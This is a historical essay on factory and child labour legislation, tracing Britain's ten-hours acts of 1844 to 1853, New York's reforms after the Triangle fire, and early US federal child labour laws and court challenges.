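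The industry was divided as well. Charles Hindley told the House that everything he owned depended on manufacturing and that he would vote for ten hours. Russell cited a report that forty of seventy mill owners around Leeds had signed a petition for the shorter day.

Four days later the House had to choose a number of hours to fill a blank in another clause. The Spectator's *Postscript* reported that members rejected twelve hours by three votes and then ten hours by seven. Both proposals failed because a few members who wanted something in between joined the coalition against each. In each division 369 members voted, and if they were the same people, at least five must have rejected both numbers. William Beckett and William Aldam had argued for an eleven-hour limit that evening.

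An eleven-hour limit looked like the obvious compromise, and Ashley had already offered to accept one for a year before the limit fell to ten. Peel's ministers refused. They dropped the bill and introduced another that was almost identical.

### May 1844: Peel threatens to resign

Ashley tried again on the new bill. His clause, which The Peel Web reprints, would have limited teenagers to eleven hours a day from October 1844 and to ten from October 1847. This time Peel told the House that if it wanted such a law, it would have to find other ministers to carry it out. The House rejected the clause by 138 votes.

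Russell complained that this put an end to all argument. In Hansard's *House of Commons* for 13 May, he described members who agreed that the working day could be cut by two hours without harm but would vote against the clause to keep Peel in office. A Tory who cared about factory children had to weigh their welfare against the prospect of a Whig government.

The division lists show that Peel's threat kept some of Ashley's supporters away and brought out many of Peel's own followers who had not voted in March, but changed very few votes. Of the 179 members who had voted with Ashley in the first division of 18 March, about 112 voted with him again in May, nine voted against him and 58 did not vote. (The lists give only surnames and initials, so these counts may be out by a few.) The government's vote rose from 170 to 297.

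The twelve-hours bill then passed by 136 votes to 7. Like the act of 1833, even this weaker law made an exception for silk. According to Hansard's *Hours of Labour in Factories*, the government proposed to let silk mills employ children between eleven and thirteen for ten hours a day, rather than six and a half, winding and throwing thread.

### What the opponents expected

The economist Nassau Senior made the most famous argument against a shorter day in *Letters on the Factory Act* (1837). He imagined a mill with £100,000 of capital that sold £115,000 worth of goods a year. It ran for eleven and a half hours a day, or twenty-three half-hours, so each half-hour brought in £5,000 a year. Senior reckoned that the first twenty half-hours only replaced the owner's capital and the next one paid for wear and tear. The last two brought in the owner's entire net profit of £10,000, so a law that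 shortened the day by an hour would eliminate it.

Senior wrongly treated the £100,000 as a cost that stays the same however long the mill runs. A mill that closes an hour earlier uses less cotton and coal, and pays less in wages if it pays by the piece. Most of the capital in his example was also in buildings and machines, which an owner does not have to replace every year.

Ashley gave the House figures that allow a better calculation. They appear in Hansard's *House of Commons* for 10 May 1844 and describe a spinning mill with £20,000 of capital:

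| | 69 hours a week | 60 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Yarn spun | 16,000 lb | 14,000 lb |
| Wages | £87.50 | £76.50 |
| Coal, oil, gas, carriage and repairs | £49.00 | £42.00 |
| Interest on capital | £19.25 | £19.25 |
| Depreciation | £19.25 | £16.50 |
| Profit | £38.50 | £38.50 |
| Cost per pound, including profit | 3.2 pence | 3.3 pence |

To keep his full profit, the owner would have to charge a tenth of a penny more for spinning each pound of yarn. If foreign competition stopped him from raising his price at all, his weekly profit would fall by roughly 15 per cent, to about £32.60. A loss of that size gave an owner good reason to oppose the bill, but it would not have come close to ruining him. The result doesn't depend on workers speeding up, since output in the example falls almost as much as hours.

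Ashley and Peel also disagreed about whether workers would speed up. One employer of 1,200 people wrote to Ashley that cutting the day from twelve hours to ten had reduced output by only a tenth or a twelfth. Peel replied with the records of a mill that had shortened its hours in 1842, where weekly output had fallen by a sixth, from 119,000 hanks of cotton to 99,172. Peel's evidence was a measurement, but from a single mill, while Ashley relied on letters from owners who favoured the bill. The effect must also have varied with the work, because a spinner who set his own pace could make up lost time more easily than someone minding a machine that ran at a fixed speed.

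Opponents worried most about competition from abroad. Henry Warburton, a radical free-trader, pointed out that by 1840 France was spinning 150 million pounds of cotton a year, more than twice what Britain had spun in 1814. Peel read out a list of working weeks in other countries, though he could not vouch for it: 78 hours in the United States, 72 to 84 in France and 72 to 90 in Prussia, against 69 in England. He asked members whether they wanted to go down to 58. Russell answered that foreign labour was often less skilled, so low wages did not always mean low costs, and that if the government was worried about competition, it could start by abolishing its own tax on raw cotton.

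Peel also objected that the bill would hurt the people it was supposed to help. He estimated that 450,000 factory workers earned an average of ten shillings a week, and that losing a sixth of their hours would amount to an income tax of about 16 per cent on the poor. Many workers believed instead that shorter hours would make labour scarce and so keep wages up, and Warburton quoted some who had told the commissioners of 1833 so. One of them thought this would hold "if you brought it down to one hour". But delegates from the mills also told members of Parliament that they would accept lower pay if necessary.

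In his speech Ashley cited the growth of cotton exports, which had risen in quantity by more than a fifth after Parliament limited cotton mills to twelve hours a day in 1819. This was weak evidence, since hardly anyone had enforced the limit.

### The narrow defeat of 1846

In January 1846 Ashley gave up his seat. Peel had decided to repeal the Corn Laws, the taxes on imported grain that kept up bread prices and landowners' rents. Ashley resigned because he had come to agree with Peel, but his constituents in Dorset had elected him to defend the laws. Fielden, who employed between 2,000 and 3,000 people, took over the ten-hours bill. He told the House that if the bill destroyed manufacturing, he would be voting to ruin himself and his family.

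The Commons debated the second reading in May, soon after passing the repeal of the Corn Laws. Russell and Macaulay spoke for the bill but wanted to reduce the working day only to eleven hours. The leading manufacturers among the free-traders, Richard Cobden and John Bright, opposed it. According to Hansard, Cobden told the House that he would protect infants by law but that adults should settle their hours with their employers. He added that Parliament represented employers more than workers, so laws about labour would eventually work against the workers.

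Muntz mentioned a rumour that the free-traders had agreed with the factory workers to support shorter hours in return for help in repealing the Corn Laws. If there was such a bargain, Cobden and Bright did not keep it. Cobden's account makes a bargain unlikely, because he said that the leaders of the ten-hours agitation had opposed his Anti-Corn Law League and that their followers had broken up free-trade meetings.

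The bill lost by ten votes. Peel did not threaten to resign this time, but his ministers still voted against it and two of his whips acted as tellers for the opponents. About 115 of the 193 members who supported the bill had voted for ten hours in at least one of the two main contests of 1844. Another 28 or so had voted against ten hours in May 1844 and had since switched sides. Those who switched included Lord George Bentinck, the leader of the Conservatives who were fighting to keep the Corn Laws.

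### Fielden's act

Peel's government fell in June 1846, a few days after the repeal of the Corn Laws passed the House of Lords. Russell became prime minister, and Fielden reintroduced his bill early in 1847. One of its sponsors was Lord John Manners, a Tory admirer of the old aristocracy. A supporter remarked in the debate that Fielden, Manners and Ashley disagreed about almost everything else.

Russell's government took no united position on the bill. Sir George Grey, the new home secretary, voted for it, while Henry Labouchere, the chief secretary for Ireland, voted against it. The bill passed its second reading by a majority of 108.

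The main dispute was now between a ten-hour day and an eleven-hour day. Bickham Escott, the member for Winchester, said in a speech recorded in Hansard that Ashley had published a letter asking the government to back eleven hours. According to Escott, Ashley expected the factory workers to accept this for two years and then judge the results. Russell also wanted eleven, because many Yorkshire mills already worked an eleven-hour day and remained profitable, whereas nobody had such evidence for ten. But the committee voted to keep ten.

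At the next stage opponents urged Russell to abandon a bill he thought risky. According to Hansard, he replied that he regretted the decision and had less confidence in the bill than before, but would still vote for it. He said he had heard of no petition against it from any large number of workers, although they would lose if wages fell. The radical John Arthur Roebuck retorted that they had not petitioned because they did not believe their wages would fall.

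So the campaigners got a stronger law than their best-known leader had been willing to settle for. The bill passed the Commons in May and became law on 8 June 1847. That evening the Lancashire Central Short Time Committee met at the Red Lion Inn in Manchester and, in a resolution printed by The Peel Web, gave thanks for the "glorious success". The act limited women and teenagers to eleven hours a day at first, and from May 1848 to ten hours a day and 58 a week.

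### Did the landowners take revenge?

A common explanation is that Tory landowners passed the act to punish manufacturers for the repeal of the Corn Laws. Parliamentary voting records provide some support for this. Bentinck and the Earl of March voted against a ten-hour limit in March and May 1844, when Peel still led a united party, but voted for it in May 1846.

Most of the evidence is against the view that landowners supported the ten-hour day in revenge for the repeal of the Corn Laws. Manners, Inglis, Colonel Charles Sibthorp and William Miles, all Tories, had voted for ten hours throughout 1844, two years before repeal. In *Voting Patterns in the British House of Commons in the 1840s* (1963), a large study of roll calls from this Parliament, William Aydelotte found that votes on factory hours did not follow the pattern of votes on free trade and other party questions, so a member's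 opinion of the Corn Laws was a poor guide to his opinion of the ten-hour day. The bill was also defeated in May 1846, when the landowners' anger should have been at its height.

The act did not depend on converts either. About 34 of the 195 members who voted for the second reading in February 1847 had voted against ten hours in May 1844. If all of them had opposed it again, the bill would still have passed by about 40 votes. Some landowners who would otherwise have voted with the manufacturers might also have stayed away out of revenge, and the voting lists cannot rule that out. But Bentinck's party could not have passed the bill alone, and the Whigs and radicals who voted with it had mostly supported repeal of the Corn Laws.

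### Where the opposition went

Between the defeat in 1846 and the victory in February 1847, the number of supporters rose only from 193 to 195, while the number of opponents fell from 203 to 87. Of the 203 who had voted against the bill in 1846, about 70 did so again, seven voted for it, and more than 120 did not vote. The main question is therefore why so many opponents stopped voting.

The change of government best explains the bill's success in 1847. In 1846 a ministry had brought its followers to the House to defeat the bill, but in February 1847 no ministry did so. According to Hansard, the tellers against it were Roebuck and John Dennistoun, who held no office. The Conservative split also matters, because Peel could no longer threaten to resign, as he had in 1844. He still spoke and voted against the bill, but he was out of office and most of his old party no longer followed him. These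 two causes are hard to separate, since the quarrel over the Corn Laws produced both. Repeal of those laws therefore helped the ten-hours bill, mainly by breaking up the organisation that had blocked it.

The trade slump probably helped too. One supporter read out figures for Manchester in February 1847: 2,240 workers were working four days a week, 3,059 three days and 520 one day, and 6,415 had no work. A man working four twelve-hour days worked only 48 hours a week, so a 58-hour limit would cost his employer nothing for the time being. At the third reading, according to Hansard, a member claimed that adults had averaged less than ten hours a day since 1837. In 1844, by contrast, trade had been recovering, and Peel had called it a bad time to restrict manufacturers.

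But the slump also gave opponents an argument, since food was scarce and expensive and families could hardly afford to lose wages. The slump can't explain why 193 members had voted for the bill the year before, but it may explain why some manufacturers stopped fighting it. The member for Stockport, who opposed the bill, said that they were "heartily tired of this question" and wanted the government to settle it.

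The workers kept up the pressure throughout. Hansard's *House Of Commons* for 17 February 1847 records petitions for the bill from "an immense number of places" and one against it from the Dundee Chamber of Commerce. Most factory workers had no vote, but some members listened to them. The member for Rochdale told the House that most of his electors disagreed with the bill. He had gone to a meeting of the town's working people, asked the men and then the women whether they would risk lower wages for it, and decided to follow them. Petitions had been arriving for years, so they do not explain why the bill passed in 1847 after failing in 1846. But Russell gave them as his reason for supporting a bill that he thought went too far.

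The vote was also easier to miss because the House took the bill on Wednesdays, when sittings ended at six. Bright complained that few members turned up before the last hours of the sitting, but the bill's supporters came anyway.

### Relays

The act limited how long a woman or teenager could work but did not set when. Under the law of 1844 they could be at work at any time between half past five in the morning and half past eight in the evening. Some owners therefore used relays, sending women and teenagers off for an hour or two at different times so that there was always someone to help the men and the engine could run for up to fifteen hours. A woman might work only ten hours and still be unable to go home for most of the day.

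In 1833 Colonel Torrens had warned of relays of children. In 1846 Henry Ward, the member for Sheffield, argued against Fielden's bill by predicting that men would go on working twelve hours with two sets of assistants. The bill's supporters could have taken his prediction as a reason to fix the hours at which everyone had to start and stop. Lancashire workers had wanted this in 1832, when they asked Parliament to stop the engines.

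Relays also made the law very hard to enforce. An inspector who found a girl at her machine at eight in the evening had to work out when she had started and how long each of her breaks had lasted. Leonard Horner, the inspector for Lancashire, had written to Senior in 1837 that a ten-hour limit would have "the most fatal consequences", but once Parliament had passed one, he prosecuted owners who used relays to get round it. Magistrates, some of them mill owners, often acquitted. In 1848 Grey advised the inspectors not to prosecute over relays unless they believed that someone had worked more than the legal hours, but Horner continued to bring these cases.

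The question reached the Court of Exchequer in Ryder v. Mills, and in February 1850 the judges ruled for the mill owner. They held that a law imposing penalties must state clearly what it forbids, and that Parliament had not clearly forbidden relays. The ten-hour limit for each woman and teenager still stood, but the campaigners had lost the common working day they had fought for.

### A longer day that inspectors could check

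Fielden could not help repair his act because he had lost his seat in the 1847 election and died in 1849. Ashley, who was back in the Commons, brought in a bill against relays. The government then offered him a bargain in which the mills would give up relays in exchange for a slightly longer working day.

| | Act of 1847 | Act of 1850 | Act of 1853 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and teenagers | 10 hours a day, 58 a week | 10½ hours a day, 60 a week | No change |
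| When they could work | Between 5.30 a.m. and 8.30 p.m. | 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., or 7 to 7 in winter, stopping at 2 p.m. on Saturdays | No change |
| When children could work | Between 5.30 a.m. and 8.30 p.m. | No change | The same hours as women and teenagers |

A twelve-hour span with an hour and a half for meals left exactly ten and a half hours for work, so relays no longer served any purpose. An inspector could detect a violation just by checking the time, because an owner who had a woman at work at seven on a summer evening was breaking the law.

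Ashley accepted the bargain because he thought the campaign could not get anything better. Many of his allies called it a betrayal. Oastler denounced him, Manners tried in the Commons to restore the ten-hour limit, and many Lancashire workers refused to forgive the loss of two hours a week that they had spent nearly twenty years winning. Their anger is understandable, but after the court's decision owners could get round the ten-hour limit every day. The workers really gave up the chance of a better law later, which depended on a Parliament that had already passed up several opportunities to enact one.

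The compromise did not apply the new span to children, so an owner could send the women home at six and keep the men at work with children as their assistants. During the passage of the bill, members argued over whether to give children the same hours. According to Hansard's *Factories Bill*, one member objected that this would put many children out of work while making little difference to most manufacturers. Parliament brought children within the same twelve-hour span in 1853, when Palmerston was home secretary. Men still had no legal limit on their hours, but in most textile mills they now stopped when everyone else did.

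Some campaigners kept asking for the missing half-hour. Dickens Journals Online records that in 1855 a member named Cobbett moved for a bill to limit women and teenagers to ten hours and to improve factory inspection. Textile workers did not get a legal and enforceable ten-hour day until 1874.

By then Senior's prediction had failed. British mills used nearly twice as much raw cotton in 1860 as in 1850, and their owners still made profits. The growing industry was able to absorb any cost of the shorter day, though faster machines, new markets and cheaper food also helped the trade, so the figures cannot show that there was no cost. In 1860, when the Commons was considering extending the factory laws to bleaching and dyeing works, Roebuck and Graham both admitted they had been wrong about the ten-hours bill.

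## New York's factory laws after the Triangle fire, 1911–1915

Reform came faster in New York than in Britain, where reformers fought for nearly twenty years over the length of a textile worker's day. New York's legislature enacted 36 labour laws from 1912 to 1914, largely on the advice of a single state commission. The laws dealt with fire, sanitation, child labour and women's working hours, and manufacturers, canners and property owners opposed many of them. Public anger over the Triangle fire led to the commission, but passing the laws also required an alliance of unions, middle-class reformers, rich New Yorkers and Tammany Hall, the Democratic Party machine in New York City, which had little record of reform.

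### The fire and the allies

The Triangle Waist Company made women's blouses on the top three floors of a ten-storey building near Washington Square. When the factory caught fire on 25 March 1911, workers on the ninth floor found exits locked, and the fire department's ladders reached only to the seventh. Most of the dead were young women. The US Department of Labor's *The New York Factory Investigating Commission* gives the death toll as 146, one more than the state counted at the time.

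The garment union had already fought Triangle in the shirtwaist makers' strike of 1909–10. According to an account on Daily Kos, 339 of the 353 firms in the employers' association signed contracts after the strike that granted most of the union's demands, including a 52-hour week. Triangle held out, so its workers had reason to want a law that could bind an employer when a strike had failed. The Women's Trade Union League, which promoted unions in unorganised trades, was also turning to legislation. According to Clara Beyer's *History of Labor Legislation for Women in Three States* (1932), its leaders had realised how much courts and legislatures affected their work, and they set up a legislative committee in December 1910.

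The day after the fire, the League hosted a meeting of several organisations. They called a rally at the Metropolitan Opera House, which led to the creation of the Committee on Safety. Prominent citizens joined the committee, and it lobbied the state government for an investigation. The state capitol had itself caught fire a few days after Triangle, which made legislators more willing to listen. The State Federation of Labor had been asking for more factory inspectors for years. One of its officers later claimed that it had forced the issue with a bill to let unions pay for inspectors from their own ranks.

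The middle-class women of the National Consumers' League and its local branches did not work in factories and had little to gain. They paid for research and for a lobbyist in Albany, Frances Perkins, who later became US Secretary of Labor. Wealthier supporters helped the New York State Factory Investigating Commission directly. The legislature initially gave the commission only $10,000 but allowed it to accept gifts. In its *Preliminary Report of the Factory Investigating Commission* (1912), the commission thanked the Committee on Safety and Robert Dowling, who dealt in real estate, for free offices. Two of its main experts worked for almost nothing. As in Oastler's campaign, people with moral motives paid costs that few factory workers could have afforded.

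Tammany had power in Albany and a different reason to use it. In 1911 the Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers for the first time in a generation, and Tammany's leader, Charles Murphy, had chosen two men under forty, Robert Wagner and Al Smith, to lead the party in the senate and the assembly. Tammany's district bosses won votes with personal favours, such as the pairs of shoes that "Big Tim" Sullivan gave to about two thousand children every year. WorldHistory.us argues that the reaction to the fire showed Tammany it could no longer win elections by appealing only to Irish voters. Many Triangle workers were Jewish or Italian immigrants. Even so, when Wagner and Smith took charge of the investigation, many people expected them to suppress it.

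### A commission that could pass its own bills

The law of 30 June 1911 created a commission of two senators, three assemblymen and four members chosen by the governor. The commission could force witnesses to testify, demand company records and hire its own staff. Wagner became chairman and Smith vice-chairman. The governor's choices included Dowling and Samuel Gompers, the president of the American Federation of Labor, so property owners and unions each had a representative on the commission.

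The fire had drawn attention to locked doors and missing fire escapes, but the commission also investigated accidents, poisoning and disease. Its members reasoned that these disabled tens of thousands of workers every year, while fires like Triangle's were rare. By the end of 1912 its inspectors had visited more than 3,000 workplaces with some 189,000 employees, and its hearings had produced about 7,000 pages of testimony. Perkins took commissioners to see factories. Investigators took jobs in canneries to observe the conditions, and the commissioners then spent a week there questioning canners and their workers.

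In 1833 British mill owners weakened the case for a ten-hour day by showing that Sadler's committee had heard only one side. New York's commission made that complaint harder to justify. It sent about thirty draft bills to several thousand people before deciding which to support. According to the *Second Report of the Factory Investigating Commission* (1913), the commission also let employers call witnesses and cross-examine its investigators. More than twenty canners attended the hearing on their industry, accompanied by lawyers. The commission also held separate sessions for foundry workers, department store employees and victims of lead poisoning.

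The commission's most unusual advantage was that the leaders who heard the evidence could also steer the bills through the legislature. The legislature kept renewing the commission until 1915, so it could return each year with more evidence and bills.

### What the laws required

Beyer counts eight laws in 1912, 25 in 1913 and three in 1914. The US Department of Labor, which includes only laws on safety and health, counts 20. The table gives the main laws, mostly from the commission's own list, which Mission US reprints in *Results of the New York State Factory Investigating Commission, 1915* (2020).

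| Year | Laws | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 8 | Registration of factories; fire drills; automatic sprinklers; no smoking in factories; medical examinations for children before they could get work permits; no work for women in the four weeks after childbirth |
| 1913 | 25 | Fire alarms, better exits and limits on the number of people in a building; rules on ventilation, lighting, washrooms and accident prevention; no night work for women in factories; no children under 14 in cannery sheds or in manufacturing at home; a larger Labor Department |
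| 1914 | 3 | Clean and ventilated shops with seats for women; a 54-hour week for women in shops; a 48-hour week for shop workers aged 14 and 15 |

The new rules also required factory doors to open outwards and stay unlocked during working hours, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Triangle Factory Laws*.

The new laws would have had little effect without inspectors. In 1912 the Labor Department had about $320,000 for overseeing more than 40,000 factories and carrying out its other duties, and some factories went more than a year without a visit. The legislature added 151 officials to the department in one year, and it became the second largest in the state government.

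The commission also wanted to change how the state made its rules. Some clauses of the old labour law were too specific to fit every industry, while others were too vague to enforce. The law required "adequate" ventilation, but inspectors had no standard for judging it. The commission therefore proposed an Industrial Board that could set detailed rules for each industry and revise them without a new act. The board would consist of the labour commissioner and four others, and the commission urged the governor to choose a representative of labour, an employer, a woman and a scientist. The legislature created the board in 1913. Seats on it could matter more to the coalition than a clause in a statute, because board members would go on writing rules after public interest had faded.

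The alliance could not pass every reform. The commission also studied wages, but *The New York Factory Investigating Commission and the Minimum Wage Movement* (1971) records that New York did not join the states that set a minimum wage for women and children in these years.

### The 54-hour bill

The alliance's hardest bargain concerned a bill that the commission had not formally recommended. It limited women of any age and boys under eighteen to 54 hours of factory work a week. The unions had been introducing versions of it since 1901, at first on behalf of textile workers. In 1908 the US Supreme Court had held that a state could limit women's hours to protect public health, so a law for women had a better chance of surviving in court than one that covered adult men.

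Unionised men nevertheless expected to benefit. Beyer judged that they talked about humanity but mainly wanted to protect themselves. Like British spinners before them, they hoped that shorter hours for women would bring shorter hours for men. They also wanted the law to support the hours that stronger unions had already won by bargaining. Sometimes they wanted women out of the trade. The moulders' union tried to bar women from the rooms where foundries made the cores for metal castings, and in 1913 it got a regulation that, according to Beyer, had the same aim.

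In 1911 the assembly passed the bill by 86 votes to 40, but the senate never voted on it. Textile mills, collar makers, canners and candy makers had all lobbied against it. According to George Martin's *How Miss Perkins Learned To Lobby*, Smith told Perkins privately that Murphy would not let the bill out of committee and that the Huyler candy company was one of the party's large donors. In September the State Federation of Labor threatened to campaign against the senate's leaders unless they passed the bill. The Democrats lost the assembly in that autumn's elections but kept the senate.

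The supporters disagreed about the canneries in 1912. The textile workers' union wanted to exempt them because it was sure that the bill would then pass. The federation's officers and the Consumers' League refused. Gotham Center's *Working Against Type* says that the federation eventually gave in. The League had promised all over the state that it never would. The two chambers then passed different bills in the last days of the session:

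| Vote in March 1912 | Canneries | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, on its own bill | Covered | 32 | 15 | Passed |
| Assembly, on its own bill | Exempt from 15 June to 15 October | 104 | 26 | Passed |
| Senate, on the assembly's bill | Exempt | 24 | 14 | Failed, two votes short of the required 26 |
| Senate, second vote on the assembly's bill | Exempt | 27 | 16 | Passed |

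Sullivan told Perkins that this was deliberate. The leaders expected her to reject the exemption, which would keep either bill from becoming law. Republicans in the assembly and Democrats in the senate could then both tell voters they had supported labour, while the donors could keep their employees working long hours.

Another lobbyist asked Perkins how many women the exemption would affect. Perkins estimated that canneries employed about 10,000 women and the state's factories about 400,000. She could not reach Florence Kelley, the League's national secretary, and the League's lawyers and several directors had told her to hold firm. She decided to accept the assembly's bill anyway. As senators crowded around to ask whether she really supported it, Pauline Goldmark, chair of the League's legislation committee, stood next to her telling them to vote no.

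Wagner, who was presiding over the senate, refused to recognise two members who tried to bring the bill up. Sullivan used his rank on the Rules Committee to force a vote, then left to catch a boat, and the bill failed by two votes. Perkins telephoned the boat and called Sullivan back for a second vote. He and his cousin ran up the hill from the river and arrived just before the roll call ended. Kelley was delighted when she heard that the bill had passed, and Goldmark changed her mind.

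The exemption seems to have gained the bill few votes that it needed. The assembly had passed a 54-hour bill without an exemption the year before, although an election had since changed its membership, and the senate had just passed one by a wide margin. The supporters still needed a single text that both chambers would pass before the session ended. Perkins accepted the canners' amendment, which took away the leaders' excuse for doing nothing.

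Perkins is the heroine of Martin's account, which relies heavily on her own memories. Beyer's is kinder to Wagner and Smith, crediting their consistent support with overcoming the manoeuvres against the bill. But people involved had reasons to be polite. A magazine article about the affair in July 1912, probably prepared with Perkins's help, left out most of Wagner's part. In her Columbia University oral history interview, Perkins recalled that Wagner "looked sulky" when the bill passed, although he had voted for it.

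### Closing part of the exemption

Beyer shows that there was a fight over extending the law to canneries and that the legislature only partly ended their exemption. Martin, however, writes that the legislature extended the law to them the next year "without much opposition". The commission heard of a cannery employee who had worked 119 hours in one week. It rejected the canners' claim that their work was more like farming than factory work, but accepted that crops could spoil unless they were processed quickly.

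The law of 1913 allowed women in canneries to work up to ten hours a day and 60 hours a week during the season. During the pea harvest, a canner could ask the Industrial Board for permission to raise the weekly limit to 66 hours. The canners and fruit growers had wanted longer hours, while the Consumers' League had wanted a limit of 60 even for peas. Women in canneries had previously had no limit in the busiest months, but their new limit was still at least six hours a week higher than that of other women in factories.

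### Employers and landlords fight back

Opponents argued mainly that the laws would raise costs and drive business away. Bakers said that closing cellar bakeries would make bread more expensive. The employers' group Associated Industries predicted that the fire rules would lead to "the wiping out of industry in this state", as quoted in the Cry Wolf Project's *Triangle Factory Laws Quotes*. In May 1914, the governors of the Real Estate Board claimed in a resolution, quoted in the Cry Wolf Project's *Building Codes*, that the laws were lowering property values and driving manufacturers out of New York.

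Even Dowling, whose offices the commission had used, called the victims of factory fires "an infinitesimal proportion of the population", according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Real Estate*. Laurence McGuire, the president of the Real Estate Board, replaced him in July 1914 and submitted a dissent from some of the commission's recommendations the following March.

That July the commission said it had not found one manufacturer who intended to leave because of the factory laws. This is some evidence against the worst predictions, but the commission was defending its own work, and a firm might keep its old factory open but build its next one in New Jersey. The canners had a better argument than most, because their competitors in other states were exempt from such limits and New York could not change that.

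The commission lost a strong supporter in 1913, when the legislature impeached and removed Governor William Sulzer. A business slump followed, made worse by the outbreak of war in Europe, and employers blamed the labour laws. The labour commissioner pointed out that business was bad all over the country, so New York's laws were unlikely to be the cause. But the laws' opponents won control of the legislature for 1915 and introduced bills to relax the fire rules, narrow the definition of a factory and let women work twelve hours a day when business required it. The canners got both chambers to approve a 72-hour week for women, with days of up to sixteen hours.

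Unions, consumers' leagues and former members of the commission's staff held a protest meeting on 26 March 1915, four years and a day after the fire. Most of the bills either failed in the legislature or, like the canners' bill, were vetoed by Governor Charles Whitman. But he signed a bill reorganising the Labor Department, and shops gained two more days a year of unlimited overtime for stocktaking.

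The coalition itself came closer to undoing its work in 1916. Leaders of the State Federation of Labor negotiated a general revision of the labour law with the manufacturers' association. The revision would have let women in canneries work twelve hours a day for twenty days in the season, and let factories suspend the 54-hour limit after a machine broke down. The bill passed easily because organised labour and organised business both supported it. But the federation had not consulted the women's unions. The Women's Trade Union League joined the Consumers' League in asking Governor Whitman to veto the bill, and he did. The women most affected by the law needed allies outside the main labour movement to defend it. In 1917 Whitman also vetoed a bill that would have let officials suspend labour laws during the war.

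### How much the fire explains

Earlier factory fires had not led to laws like these, and the number of deaths alone cannot explain the difference. The US Department of Labor notes that a mining disaster at Monongah, West Virginia, had killed 354 people a few years earlier. The Triangle fire happened in the middle of New York City, where a funeral procession of more than 100,000 people drew some 400,000 spectators. Unions, reformers and a new generation of Democratic leaders were also already in place to use the public's anger.

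The evidence for the fire's influence is strongest on fire safety. Three weeks before the fire, a lawyer for property owners had objected to an official order to install sprinklers in some warehouses, calling them "cumbersome and costly". The following year, the legislature required sprinklers in some factories. The federation had also repeatedly failed to get more inspectors, which suggests that the Labor Department would have grown more slowly without the fire and the commission that followed.

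The fire explains much less about working hours. The campaign for a 54-hour week was already ten years old, and the senate let the bill die in 1911 even though its session lasted until October, more than six months after the fire. Massachusetts adopted a 54-hour week for women that year, and California adopted an eight-hour day, which Beyer credits entirely to organised labour. New York might well have limited women's hours within a few years without the fire, though the commission's hearings probably made it happen sooner.

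Tammany was also slow to change its position. In Martin's account, its leaders were still trying to kill the 54-hour bill a year after the fire. Voters' response after the bill passed seems to have persuaded Murphy. When Perkins asked him some years later to support a bill on factory buildings, he told her that he had opposed the 54-hour bill but had noticed that it "made us many votes", and he promised to tell his members to help with the new one.

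## Child labour and working hours in United States federal law, 1916–1941

New York's canners had complained that the state's limits on hours did not bind their competitors elsewhere. A federal law could meet that complaint by covering every state. Congress tried four times to restrict child labour nationwide, and the first three attempts failed although large majorities in Congress had supported them. The fourth lasted, although it was much harder to pass because it also set a minimum wage and a standard working week for adults.

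| Measure | Method | Support in Congress | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keating-Owen Act, 1916 | Ban on shipping goods between states | House 337–46, Senate 52–12 | Supreme Court struck it down, 5–4, in 1918 |
| Child labour tax, 1919 | Tax of 10 per cent on net profits | Passed as part of a revenue law | Supreme Court struck it down, 8–1, in 1922 |
| Child Labor Amendment, 1924 | New power for Congress to legislate | House 297–69, Senate 61–23 | 28 states ratified it; 36 had to |
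| Fair Labor Standards Act, 1938 | Ban on shipping goods, with wage and hour rules | House 291–89, Senate without a recorded vote | Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in 1941 |

### Two laws and two defeats in court

By 1916 virtually every state had a child labour law, according to Howard Samuel's *Troubled passage* (2000), a history of the unions' part in the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938. But a mill owner in a strict state had to compete with mills elsewhere that could hire younger children for longer hours. The National Child Labor Committee, a reform group, wanted a federal law to set a common standard, and southern cotton manufacturers led the opposition. President Woodrow Wilson had doubted that Congress had the power to pass such a law, but in the summer of 1916, a few months before he stood for re-election, he pressed the Senate to act.

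The Keating-Owen Act used Congress's power over trade between the states to restrict child labour without banning it directly. A factory could not ship goods to another state if it had employed children under 14 in the previous thirty days. The same ban applied if children of 14 or 15 had worked there at night, for more than eight hours a day or for more than six days a week. Mines could not ship their output to other states if they employed anyone under 16. The act did not cover farms.

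The act was in force for only nine months. Southern mill owners backed a suit to stop the government from enforcing it, brought by Roland Dagenhart, whose two sons worked in a cotton mill in Charlotte, North Carolina. In Hammer v. Dagenhart (1918), the Supreme Court ruled for him by one vote. The majority held that Congress could keep lottery tickets and impure food out of interstate trade because those things did harm when they arrived, but that cloth was harmless whoever had made it. It also rejected the argument that Congress could use its power over trade to protect employers in states with strict child labour laws from competitors in states with lax ones.

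Congress then turned to its power to tax. A revenue law of February 1919 imposed a tax of a tenth of a year's net profits on any factory or mine that broke roughly the same limits on age and hours. The Drexel Furniture Company of North Carolina paid $6,312.79 for employing a boy under 14, then sued for a refund. In Bailey v. Drexel Furniture (1922), eight of the nine justices held that the tax was really a penalty, because an employer owed the same tenth whether he had used one child for a day or hundreds for a year, and owed nothing if he had not known the child's age.

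### The coalition against the amendment

The reformers now had to change the Constitution. Their amendment would have given Congress the power to limit, regulate and prohibit the labour of people under 18. President Calvin Coolidge supported it. Fascinating Politics' *How They Voted* (2023) shows that opposition in Congress came mostly from Democrats. House Republicans voted for it 168 to 13 and House Democrats 127 to 56, while Senate Democrats split 19 to 17.

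An amendment also needed the approval of three-quarters of the states, which then meant 36 out of 48, so thirteen states could stop it. Since both chambers of a state legislature normally had to agree, opponents needed to defeat it in only one chamber in each of those thirteen states.

Opponents of the child labour amendment also formed a coalition of different interests to block it. The National Association of Manufacturers did not want Congress to have more power over factories. Farm groups, including the American Farm Bureau Federation, feared that Congress might stop a farmer's 17-year-old son from working on his father's land. Cardinal William O'Connell, the Catholic archbishop of Boston, warned that the government would come between parents and their children. But Father John Ryan, a leading Catholic writer on labour questions, supported the amendment.

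The amendment's form helped unite its opponents. Farmers had had little reason to fight Keating-Owen because it did not cover farms. The amendment, however, granted a general power without listing exemptions, and a promise by its supporters to leave farms alone would not have bound a later Congress. Reformers could therefore no longer head off a group's opposition by writing an exemption for it.

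Massachusetts held an advisory referendum on the child labour amendment in November 1924. The state had reason to support the amendment, because it already had strict child labour laws and its textile mills were losing business to the South. But the state's main manufacturers' association and O'Connell campaigned against it, and voters rejected it by about 697,000 to 241,000. A federal law would probably have raised costs for the southern rivals of many Massachusetts mills, but the mills' owners may have worried more about what else Congress could do with the new power.

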